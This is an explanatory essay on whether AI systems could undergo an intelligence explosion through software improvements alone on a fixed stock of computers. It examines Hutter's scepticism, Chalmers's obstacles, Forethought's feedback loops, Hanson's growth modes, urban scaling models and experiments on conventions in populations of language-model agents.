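# Can an intelligence explosion happen on fixed computing power?

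## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, quickly raising machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Most accounts of it assume that computers improve too. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter noted that most of the proposed routes, from scanned human brains to programs that learn from experience, involve running intelligent software "on increasingly powerful hardware". The question is whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion if the hardware stayed the same.

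AI researchers usually call computing power "compute". The word can mean a rate, in operations per second, or an amount, in total operations performed. Compute is fixed when the stock of computers does not grow, so the rate stays constant.

### Good's argument and the three loops

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that people would never need to invent anything again. He had already reached this conclusion in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he assumed only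 a machine good enough to design a better one.

An intelligence explosion requires repeated improvement, not just one good design. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), spells out the loop that Good left implicit, in which a first AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at other intellectual work. But repetition alone does not guarantee a large total gain. If the first redesign added ten points on some scale of ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, the machines would go on improving forever but never gain twenty points. Good did not say how large the gains would be or how long each round would take, and much of the later debate is about those two quantities.

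Good also left open whether machines would improve through better programs, better parts or both. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI systems find better training methods, better data and better ways of using a finished model, and the improved models then find further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, factories make the better chips, and AI systems running on those chips design even better ones. In the chip production loop, robots do everything from mining the raw materials to building and operating the factories, which increases the number of chips. The loops have very different delays. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. A new chip technology takes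 many months to pass through the factories and into a stock of new chips, and a new factory takes years to build.

Hutter had made a similar distinction in 2012 between an "inward" explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into more and more efficient computers, and an "outward" one, which turns more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency. Both raise total compute, so holding compute fixed rules them out, along with the two chip loops, and leaves only the software loop.

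### What AI systems use compute for

Software improvements still need computers to run on, and AI companies use theirs in three main ways. The first is training, in which a program runs data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs are good. The second is experiments, which researchers run at various scales before the full training run to learn which ideas to include in it. The third is running the finished model, which the field calls inference. This takes compute every time the model answers a customer or writes a line of code, and a thousand copies running at once take a thousand times as much as one.

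Final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, meaning training material that AI models generate. These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so their share of the operations performed may be smaller. Serving customers also takes a large part of total compute. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), reports that about half of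 OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference.

If copies of AI systems did the research, they would need compute both to think and to run experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, allocates only 5 to 10 per cent of the leading company's compute to running the automated researchers, compared with 35 per cent for their experiments and 20 per cent for synthetic data. If the stock of computers is fixed, compute used for one purpose is unavailable for the others, so running more researchers means running fewer experiments unless the software comes to need less compute.

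### Algorithmic improvement and effective compute

Reducing the compute that software needs to run is one kind of algorithmic improvement, a term that covers any gain in AI performance that does not come from more compute. The name is slightly misleading because better training data counts too, and many writers say "software progress" instead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual measure, which is the factor by which the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that factor.

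Suppose a machine performs 10²¹ operations per second, roughly the peak rate of a million Nvidia H100 chips. If each copy of an AI model needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, the top of the range that Hutter cites for a human brain, the machine can run 100,000 copies. If someone then improves the software so that it needs a tenth of the operations, the same machine can run a million copies at the old speed, or the original 100,000 at ten times the speed.

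The owner can also use a saving in training to build a more capable model. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy the whole machine for about twelve days. After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, the same twelve days would produce a model that would have taken 10²⁸ operations, and nearly four months, with the old methods. Gains of that size may be fairly ordinary. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post, gives a best guess of around tenfold a year for software progress, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The post presents its writer's views, not necessarily those of Epoch AI.

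Effective compute is a convenient measure with known faults. Some advances let a model do something new, and nobody has a good way to convert them into an equivalent number of operations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation. The measure also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which appears to be false for some important methods.

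### Senses of "fixed"

"Fixed compute" can mean a limit on the whole machine or on each mind that runs on it, and the two limits have different consequences. Hutter considered both, including a case in which a society of software minds runs on a fixed total. The minds can still divide that total in different ways. The machine in the example could run 100,000 minds at 10¹⁶ operations per second each, or a single mind at 10²¹. A fixed total therefore lets one mind gain compute by taking it from the others, until it uses the whole machine.

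In Hutter's other case, total compute grows, but all of the new compute goes to additional minds, so each mind's share stays the same. He held that each individual's intelligence must then stay bounded, even with better algorithms, while the growing society, taken as one large organism, might or might not undergo an explosion. Limits on a mind with a fixed share therefore do not by themselves establish limits on a society with a fixed total. Forethought's software explosion concerns a fixed total, in which the amount of hardware stays constant and the AI systems may use it however they like.

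A constant rate of computation is also different from a constant amount. A machine that performs 10²¹ operations per second performs about 3 × 10²⁸ in a year and ten times that in a decade, so its owner can always train a bigger model by waiting longer. But each doubling of the total takes twice as long as the one before. After the first year, the total takes one more year to double, two more to double again, and four more after that. This is much slower growth than AI companies are used to, since they have been multiplying their compute every year.

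### Explosion and singularity

Hutter defined an intelligence explosion loosely, as rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level. A singularity is stricter, because some measurable quantity must become infinite in a finite time. He quotes a 1996 argument for a singularity by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which assumes that computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs with human ability do the research, the next doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the doublings after that take one year, six months, three months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed has doubled infinitely often. The argument relies on ever faster computers, so it gives no direct support to an explosion on fixed computing power.

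Few people argue that intelligence would actually become infinite. Hutter thought that the laws of physics would probably prevent it, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. A model in which intelligence becomes infinite may still describe a long period of real growth before some limit is reached. So proving that intelligence must stay finite would rule out a singularity, but an explosion would still be possible.

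Growth is exponential when a quantity doubles at equal intervals. It is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the last, which may or may not lead to a singularity. It levels off when the gains shrink and the quantity settles near a ceiling. Growth that levels off can still be an explosion if the ceiling is far above the human level. If the ceiling is only a little above the starting point, even a very abrupt rise is only a transition to a new level.

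It is also unclear which quantity has to rise. A million copies do more work in a day than 100,000, and faster copies finish sooner, but neither change necessarily makes any copy more intelligent. A rapid rise in how fast minds run is a speed explosion. Hutter doubted that this amounts to an intelligence explosion, because if two programs behave identically but one is faster, it is far from obvious that the faster one is more intelligent. Ord similarly writes that recent economic models of AI research strictly describe an "efficiency explosion", because the quantity that grows in them is computational efficiency. He still finds the models useful as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

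### Why hold compute fixed when it is growing

In practice, computing power is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about a seventeenfold increase. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing by a factor of four each year. Across the industry, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

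The fixed case is still informative, mainly because sceptics have usually expected hardware to stall an explosion. New chips need factories, which take years to build. If software could sustain an explosion without new chips, that delay would offer no protection, and dangerous capabilities might arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Forethought adds that many proposals for governing AI rely on counting chips or setting thresholds for training compute, and fast software progress would make both measures outdated. Forethought also regards its fixed-compute analysis as conservative because hardware will in fact keep growing, so the actual chance of an explosion may be higher than the analysis finds.

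AI companies made their recent software progress while their computing power was multiplying, so that progress is indirect evidence of what research could achieve if computing power stayed fixed. This uncertainty allows for three positions.

Hutter argues that a society of software minds on fixed compute might go through sudden transitions or collapses, but that an intelligence explosion "seems implausible", even with better algorithms. Forethought holds that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each software improvement could plausibly speed up the next enough to produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, on unchanged hardware. Critics reply that research needs experiments as well as thought. If neither can readily replace the other, they argue, the acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute", as an Epoch AI post quoted in Forethought's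 *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts it.

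## Hutter's argument against an explosion on fixed computers

Hutter wrote *Can Intelligence Explode?* as a companion to *The Singularity*, an article by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), and he agreed with nearly all of it. Chalmers had broken Good's argument into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false, but he had left intelligence undefined. Hutter wanted to know what it would mean for intelligence to explode, and he mentioned his doubt about fixed computers only briefly while exploring that question.

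### A society of software minds

Hutter imagines a virtual world inhabited by many software minds, such as the online world Second Life populated with scanned human brains. The minds have some freedom, and they both cooperate and compete. He also assumes that they are intelligent enough to build a next generation more intelligent than themselves. He therefore accepts that Good's loop can start, so his doubt about fixed compute must concern how far it would go.

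The minds compete mainly for compute. Hutter expects them to use all the compute there is, and minds that seek more of it to spread while others die out. A mind with better algorithms gets more from its share, which helps it compete. But on a fixed computer, it can increase its share only by taking compute from others.

In the fixed case, the inhabitants would find it easier than people do to copy objects and to direct evolution, but they could not build faster computers. They would still have inventions, fashions and art. Hutter regards most of this as ordinary change, much like what happens when a human society discovers a natural resource or runs out of one. The society might also go through sudden phase transitions or collapses, he writes, "but an intelligence explosion with fixed comp, even with algorithmic improvements seems implausible". ("Comp" is his abbreviation for computational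 resources.)

Hutter gives almost no argument for this judgement before moving on to his default scenario, a world with growing compute. He was not sceptical about that scenario. Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on his own article in *The Singularity: A Reply*, and counted Hutter's among about four that wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity.

Elsewhere in his paper, Hutter holds that a mind with limited compute has limited intelligence, that speed is not the same thing as intelligence, and that intelligence may have a maximum. These ideas could be used to defend his remark about fixed compute, but he did not present them that way, so any argument built from them is a reconstruction.

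### Limited compute, limited intelligence

Hutter claims that a mind with a constant share of compute has bounded intelligence, even with better algorithms. The claim extends to a society with a fixed total amount of compute, because neither the society nor any mind in it can ever have more than the whole machine.

This conclusion is sound but weak. A machine with fixed speed and memory has some best possible performance, but that limit need not be near the human level. If the first minds wasted most of their operations, they could improve enormously before reaching it.

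### Faster or smarter

To separate speed from intelligence, Hutter considers an agent and its environment. If both run twice as fast, they go through the same interaction in half the time, and without an outside clock nobody inside could tell. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information before each action but has less time to think about it. Hutter suspects that the gains from more thinking and more information are both limited. A mind with limited compute can use only so much information, and extra thinking may extract only so much from limited information.

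Hutter extends the point to software, so he doubts that the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent. If he is right, an algorithmic improvement that only saves operations does not by itself contribute to an intelligence explosion.

However, a program can put the saved operations to use. A simple chess program examines every sequence of moves up to some depth and picks the best first move. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard shortcut, skips sequences that cannot affect the choice, so the program finds an equally good move with less work. If every position offers 30 legal moves, looking eight moves ahead means examining about 656 billion final positions. With pruning, the number falls to about 1.6 million in the best case. If the program uses the saved time to search further, it can look almost twice as far ahead on the same computer, and it will usually play much better.

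Hutter acknowledges that many AI algorithms give better answers when they have more compute, and he concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. He adds that in realistic learning problems these algorithms usually stop improving before reaching the best possible result. Savings like the one from pruning are also hard to repeat, because a program that already prunes perfectly cannot make the same gain again. An explosion would therefore require a long series of different discoveries.

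Chalmers answered that algorithmic changes would probably make qualitative differences, which the inhabitants would notice even if everything was also speeding up. He thought people could distinguish algorithmic improvements from gains in speed reasonably well, and could then stipulate which ones count as intelligence. On fixed hardware, though, every gain in speed is an algorithmic improvement, so this distinction matters less than whether the minds use the computation they save to do the same things sooner or to make better decisions.

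### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

Hutter's suggestion that intelligence has a maximum relies on a formal definition, which he and the AI researcher Shane Legg set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In mathematical form, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate, including the agent's goal there. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. The total score also lies between 0 and 1. The chess computer Deep Blue would score poorly because it could only play chess.

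AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and considers simpler hypotheses more probable. As observations come in, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them. It then chooses the actions that lead to the most long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses and weighted by their probability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Hutter and Legg, explains that a specialist may beat AIXI in a particular environment, but no agent can beat its weighted average.

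No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the calculation involves infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. A practical test also has to approximate the score, which is computable only asymptotically (Legg, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

Genewein and colleagues list several criticisms of the theory. An average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for an AI system that has to work in this one. The weights in that average depend on the programming language used to measure program length. The theory also models AIXI as separate from its environment, whereas a real machine is part of the world and runs on hardware that its actions can affect.

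AIXI's maximum score does not rule out an explosion on fixed computers, though it seems to support Hutter's doubt. He writes of this maximum that "at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible", then questions that reading. AIXI has unlimited compute, so its score is an upper limit for every machine, however large. If that limit ruled out an explosion on fixed computers, it would also rule one out on growing computers, where Hutter thought an explosion possible. A fixed computer has its own, lower limit, which we can't work out from AIXI's score.

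### Chess and the choice of scale

Hutter illustrates the idea of a maximum with games. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a simple program could play perfectly, and extra speed would not make it more intelligent. Chess could also be played perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but that search is far too large to carry out. Chess programs can therefore keep improving without reaching perfect play.

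Suppose that perfect chess play has intelligence 1, and that the best program at time t has intelligence t. The program improves at a steady rate and approaches the maximum as t approaches 1. Its score can also be defined as 1/(1 − I), where I is its intelligence on the original scale. This new score is 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99, and 1,000 when I is 0.999. It becomes infinite at time 1, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, although changing the scale does not change how well the program plays. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because an improvement of 0.001 seems tiny wherever it occurs.

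Rescaling can also make explosive growth look steady. Chalmers points out that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. If an ability doubles every round, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, its logarithm to base 2 rises by 1 each round, from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3. Neither curve shows whether an explosion has happened unless there is some independent reason to care about its scale. Similarly, a score on Hutter's own measure can never exceed 1, but this may not limit the practical differences between agents.

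Hutter recognises this and allows for an exception. In a society of minds that are all close to AIXI, a tiny lead in the score might determine which minds survive or gain power. He compares this to sports in which a split second decides who wins everything, and admits that the analogy is weak. Even if it holds, the winner need not be much more intelligent than the loser, so the world could change greatly without much change in intelligence.

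### Where extra compute goes

When compute grows instead of staying fixed, Hutter expects very different results depending on how the society uses the additional compute.

| What happens to compute | Effect on each mind | What Hutter expects |
|---|---|---|
| The total stays fixed | Better algorithms, but no new hardware | Ordinary change, perhaps sudden transitions; an explosion seems implausible |
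| Growth speeds up the minds and their world equally | No noticeable change, except that the outside world seems to slow down | A speed explosion that the minds do not experience |
| Growth adds more minds | The same compute and a bounded intelligence | Faster invention; the society as a whole might explode |
| Growth gives each mind more compute | Rising intelligence under competition | A society that approaches AIXI, whether or not this counts as an explosion |

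A society on fixed hardware could use algorithmic improvements in the same three ways, since more efficient software raises effective compute just as new hardware does. So if Hutter thinks an explosion is possible when hardware grows but implausible when only algorithms improve, he must expect algorithmic gains to be much smaller than hardware gains or to run out much sooner. His position depends on this expectation about algorithmic gains, but he gives no estimate of them in his paper.

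In the case of more minds, Hutter's other exception is a growing society that might explode as a single "super-organism". Larger societies can produce more inventions in a given time, but Hutter is not confident that an explosion would follow. Ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single insects, but it is not obvious that this effect continues at every size. Hutter also sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part.

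The super-organism is harder to create on fixed compute, because more minds means less compute for each unless the software needs less compute to run. Genewein and colleagues describe specialisation as one way a society might still improve. Specialised members need fewer resources for the same work, and the society can use the savings to specialise further. Their human example is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food. They caution that present groups of AI systems often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, and that specialisation may play only a minor part.

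### Room below the ceiling

An explosion need not be infinite, so a ceiling on intelligence prevents one only if the ceiling is close to the human level or progress towards it is slow. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum, although he cannot rule it out. Behaviour that seems irrational sometimes makes sense once people understand the goals behind it, so humans may be better at achieving their goals than they seem. But humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and Hutter sees no good reason why the series should end with humans. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts the intelligence of groups of AI systems. Neither opinion shows how far beyond human intelligence a machine of fixed size could get, and estimating that requires evidence about actual algorithms.

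The strongest support for Hutter's judgement is the amount of compute that improvement seems to require. Researchers have designed computable approximations to AIXI that get better with more compute, but Genewein and colleagues report that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains in intelligence. Suppose that each extra point on some test of general ability takes ten times as many operations. On a fixed machine, software that became a million times more efficient would gain only six points. If gains in intelligence generally require this much compute, even huge algorithmic progress might raise intelligence only modestly.

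But successful AI systems search selectively rather than by brute force. A strong chess program examines only a small fraction of the possible games because it can judge well which moves deserve attention. According to Genewein and colleagues, breakthroughs come mainly from making a search more efficient in this way, not from giving the same search more compute. They add that the assumptions that make a search efficient also tend to limit how good its results can become. Further progress then requires better assumptions. A society of software minds could in principle keep finding them, so whether the objection about compute holds depends on how hard each new one is to find.

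### Chalmers's obstacles

Chalmers had already examined why the search for better designs might stall. His version of Good's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence multiplies by 100 within 49 generations.

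Chalmers calls the ways in which such a process could fail "structural obstacles". Human intelligence might be close to the upper limit. Higher intelligence might be possible, but humans might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or the returns might diminish, with each generation gaining less than the one before. He also considers a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve even though much better designs exist.

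He thinks none of these obstacles is likely to be decisive. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit. Human skill at programming suggests that people can build systems that surpass them. A local maximum need not trap designers, because they can vary a system in an enormous number of ways and can jump to a distant design without passing through the designs in between.

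Chalmers worries more about diminishing returns. His main reply is that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design. He contrasts Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing of comparable importance. The example suggests that talent matters a great deal, but it covers only one step, so it does not show that the second, tenth or fortieth generation of machines would find improvements as large as the first did. In his later reply to commentators, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis. Hutter was one of them, although his judgement about fixed compute implies that the thesis fails when hardware does not grow.

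Chalmers classes shortages of resources separately as "situational defeaters", circumstances that stop systems from using an ability they have. He observes that most feedback loops in nature end because they run out of something such as energy, but he expects energy to suffice for many generations of machines. He does not discuss a fixed stock of computers. He admits that a lack of resources could also count as a lack of ability, and a fixed computer is a good example of this ambiguity. A mind running on one might know how to find a better design but lack the computing power to carry out the search. The next generation would then arrive late or not at all, whether one calls this a shortage of compute or diminishing returns.

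One part of Chalmers's analysis weakens the objections that depend on the meaning of intelligence. He shows that the argument works for any ability that increases in proportion to itself, and for any other abilities that reliably increase with it. In his example, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still, programming ability could explode, and some kinds of reasoning might improve with it. This would be true whether or not the result counted as intelligence. It remains uncertain how many other abilities would follow.

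Chalmers also argues that speed and numbers might be enough even if algorithms were already close to their limits. His example is a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. This is much harder on fixed compute. A hundred people working around the clock for five years do about 16 billion person-seconds of thinking, while a machine that runs 100,000 minds at human speed does only 100,000 person-seconds each second. To do the same work in one second, its software would have to become about 160,000 times more efficient, and the minds would have to do nearly all the work in parallel. But a gain that large would be impossible if algorithms were already close to their limits, as Chalmers supposes.

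### Hutter's later statements

Hutter has continued to describe superintelligence largely as a problem of computation. In a 2024 keynote, he said that with infinite compute "we would already be able to have superintelligence", but that even Google does not have enough. The transcript is on an internet forum page, *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, and the date is from his personal website, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. The abstract of a later talk, published by AIML (2025), a machine learning institute in Adelaide, similarly says that his theory reduces all conceptual problems of AI to "pure computational questions".

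These remarks fit his 2012 judgement, since they treat compute as the missing ingredient. They do not settle whether an explosion can happen on fixed computers, because researchers can tackle a computational problem either with more computers or with an algorithm that needs fewer operations. AIXI shows what an agent could do with unlimited compute, but not how little compute a cleverer program would need to come close.

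*From AGI to ASI* leaves the question more open than the 2012 paper. Genewein and colleagues write that if AI systems improve themselves, their capabilities could explode, taper out fairly quickly, or do anything in between. They expect some friction even if AI systems do all the research, because training models and running experiments still take time and compute. Hutter may not have changed his mind, since the paper has fourteen authors and most of its scenarios assume that effective compute keeps growing about tenfold per year.

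It does include an example of a machine that improved itself rapidly and then stopped improving. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A search found better moves than its neural network had suggested, training taught the network to suggest those moves directly, and the improved network then guided a better search. AlphaZero far surpassed the best human players without any change to its basic design. The gains from each round then diminished, and its performance levelled off.

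## Sudden transitions and collapses in societies of AIs

Hutter doubted that a society of AIs with fixed computing power could have an intelligence explosion, but he thought it might have "weak singularities", his term for sudden phase transitions or collapses. He gave no example of either.

A phase transition occurs when a small change in conditions tips a system into a different lasting state. Water one degree above freezing turns to ice if it cools by two degrees, and it stays ice while the cold lasts. A collapse is a rapid loss of size or organisation that is hard to reverse. For years, a fishing fleet may catch fish slightly faster than they breed with little visible effect, until too few remain to breed and the fishery fails. The individual parts need not change in either case. Ice has the same molecules as liquid water, and the fishermen are as skilled after the collapse as before.

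### Hanson's growth modes

Hutter does offer one historical comparison. If engineering difficulties stop the growth of computing early, he writes, the outcome may be less a singularity than "a phase transition à la Hanson". The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had modelled the world economy over two million years as a series of "modes", each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. He gave rounder figures in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

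| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Possible next mode | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

Hanson's forecast, in the last row, is faster than his own ratios imply. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives about three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. The forecast is closer to the one in his 2000 paper. There he estimated that the economy will eventually double every 6.3 years, because the transition to the industrial mode is still under way, and from that he calculated a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

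These jumps were sudden for their time. The change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry a few hundred, in each case much less time than the economy took to double under the old mode of growth. Between jumps, growth was fairly steady. Hanson explains that innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. If the two effects roughly cancel, the growth rate stays constant.

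In a runaway, each gain shortens the wait for the next, so a jump to a faster steady rate is not a runaway. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but each doubling still takes a month in the second year. In Hanson's model, another jump requires another rare innovation on the scale of farming or industry, and growth within a mode does not guarantee one. Steady growth at such a rate would still transform the world, and Hanson expects it to reach physical limits within a few decades.

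His next mode requires only that machines do most mental work as well as people do, not that they become more intelligent than people. He gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories can make machine workers faster than people can raise and educate children. Computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows. And a faster-growing economy puts more effort into better computers. On a fixed stock of computers, the first reason stops applying once the computers are fully used, the second does not apply, and the third applies only to software. The jump would then depend entirely on software that needs less compute for the same work.

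The historical pattern is also thin evidence for a forecast, since it contains only two transitions. Hanson tested his method by fitting it to the data up to 1900. One version predicted 35-fold growth in the world economy over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version he preferred predicted only 22-fold. Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* adds that the record might reflect one continuous acceleration rather than separate modes.

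### Growth that runs into limits

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treated growth as continuous, using some data from Hanson. The world's population took about 1,600 years to grow from 300 million to 600 million, but only 47 years, from 1927 to 1974, to grow from 2 billion to 4 billion. In their model, more people produce more technology, which lets the Earth support more people, so the growth rate rises with the population. The curve that fits this history becomes infinite around 2052, plus or minus ten years.

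Johansen and Sornette read the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as a forecast of an infinite population. They expected friction and the finite size of the Earth to smooth it out. They thought the change might already have begun, because population growth had peaked in 1970 at 2.1 per cent a year. Their date deserves little confidence. A simpler curve fitted to the same population figures gave 2078, and a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had named Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed. Johansen and Sornette also counted both the acceleration of population growth and its later slowdown as signs of the same transition, so it is hard to say what evidence would have contradicted them.

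One of their equations is more useful for the question of fixed computers. It describes how fast knowledge A grows when the number of researchers is constant and they have capital K, such as machines:

dA/dt = b × A^θ × K^β

If capital is also constant, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time only if θ is above 1, which means doubling existing knowledge more than doubles the rate of discovery. If knowledge helps to produce more capital, θ and β only need to add up to more than 1. Holding the machines fixed therefore makes a singularity harder to reach but does not rule it out. For software minds the equation is a little too strict, because better software can also run more researchers on the same machines.

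Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) show in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* how the same kind of growth can turn into collapse. They found that many quantities grow in proportion to a city's population raised to a power β. For new patents in the United States, β was 1.27, so a city twice as large typically produced 2.4 times as many. For total wages, β was 1.12. The number of petrol stations grew more slowly than the population, with a β of 0.77.

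They then assumed that a city spends its resources on maintaining its present inhabitants and adding new ones. If N is the population, Y₀ × N^β the city's resources, R the cost of maintaining one person and E the cost of adding one, then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N

When β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses up all the resources and the population levels off. When β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1, a larger city has more resources per person, so a city that starts above a certain size grows faster and faster, and its population becomes infinite in finite time. A city that starts below that size has too few resources for maintenance and shrinks.

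Suppose β is 1.2 and a city of 100,000 people can just maintain itself. A city of a million then has 58 per cent more resources per person and grows faster and faster. But resources are limited, and if shortages raise the cost of maintaining each person by 60 per cent, the city can no longer cover its costs and begins to shrink. As it shrinks, the same feedback that sped up its growth lowers its resources per person, which widens the shortfall and speeds up the decline.

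A city can escape by making a major innovation, which resets the equation and starts a new cycle of growth, but the larger the city, the sooner it needs the next innovation. The cycle lasts a few decades for a city of a million, and in the example above it would last only 63 per cent as long for a city of ten million. Bettencourt and colleagues found such a pattern in the history of New York, where periods of accelerating growth alternated with brief slowdowns.

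Most of the evidence for the theory compares different cities at one time, but the equation describes one city as it grows. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* found that scaling across cities may differ from scaling within one city over time. Runaway innovation also depends on the model's assumptions. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) modelled inventors who combine existing inventions into new ones. When old inventions remained available for new combinations, a singularity could appear, but only under some conditions.

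Unlike most resources that a city can exhaust, compute is renewed constantly. A computer can perform as many operations tomorrow regardless of how its users used it today. If the supply in the city equation is a constant C, the population settles at C/R, the number of minds that the machine can run. A machine with room for 100,000 minds fills up and stays full. Scarce compute alone therefore produces a plateau. A collapse would need a further cause, such as a breakdown of cooperation among the minds or damage to something they all rely on, such as shared software.

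### Experiments with populations of language models

Researchers have begun to observe such breakdowns in small groups of language models, the neural networks that produce text in systems such as ChatGPT. In these experiments, each copy of a model acts as a separate "agent". The agents' memories, strategies and circumstances change, but the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, so any sudden shift in the group happens without a more capable model.

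*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how groups of AI agents agree on a name. A typical group had 24 agents. At each step, two random agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over. With three of the four models, the whole group agreed by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed.

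Next, the researchers started with groups that already agreed on one of two names and added a committed minority that always used the other. The whole group switched only if the minority reached a critical size. This threshold ranged from 2 per cent of the population for one version of Meta's Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent for the older Llama 2. Populations of a slightly newer model, Llama 3.1, abandoned the weaker of the two names without any committed minority.

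People show similar tipping points. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates of the tipping point between 3.5 and 40 per cent, and describes an online experiment with 194 people in ten groups. According to Ashery and colleagues, the human experiments support a threshold of about 25 per cent.

These switches are phase transitions, since one extra agent can tip the group from one stable convention to another. Tests of single agents did not predict which convention would win. Before they had any encounters to remember, Llama 3.1 agents chose the letters Q and M about equally often. By their third encounter they favoured M by 56 per cent to 44, and groups tended to settle on M.

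Critics objected that such results look the same as data leakage, in which a model repeats patterns from its training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the objection does not account for the tipping points or for the group preferences that single agents lacked. The dispute matters for claims about how AI systems form norms, but it matters less for Hutter's weak singularities, because the groups switched suddenly whether or not the models had read about similar games.

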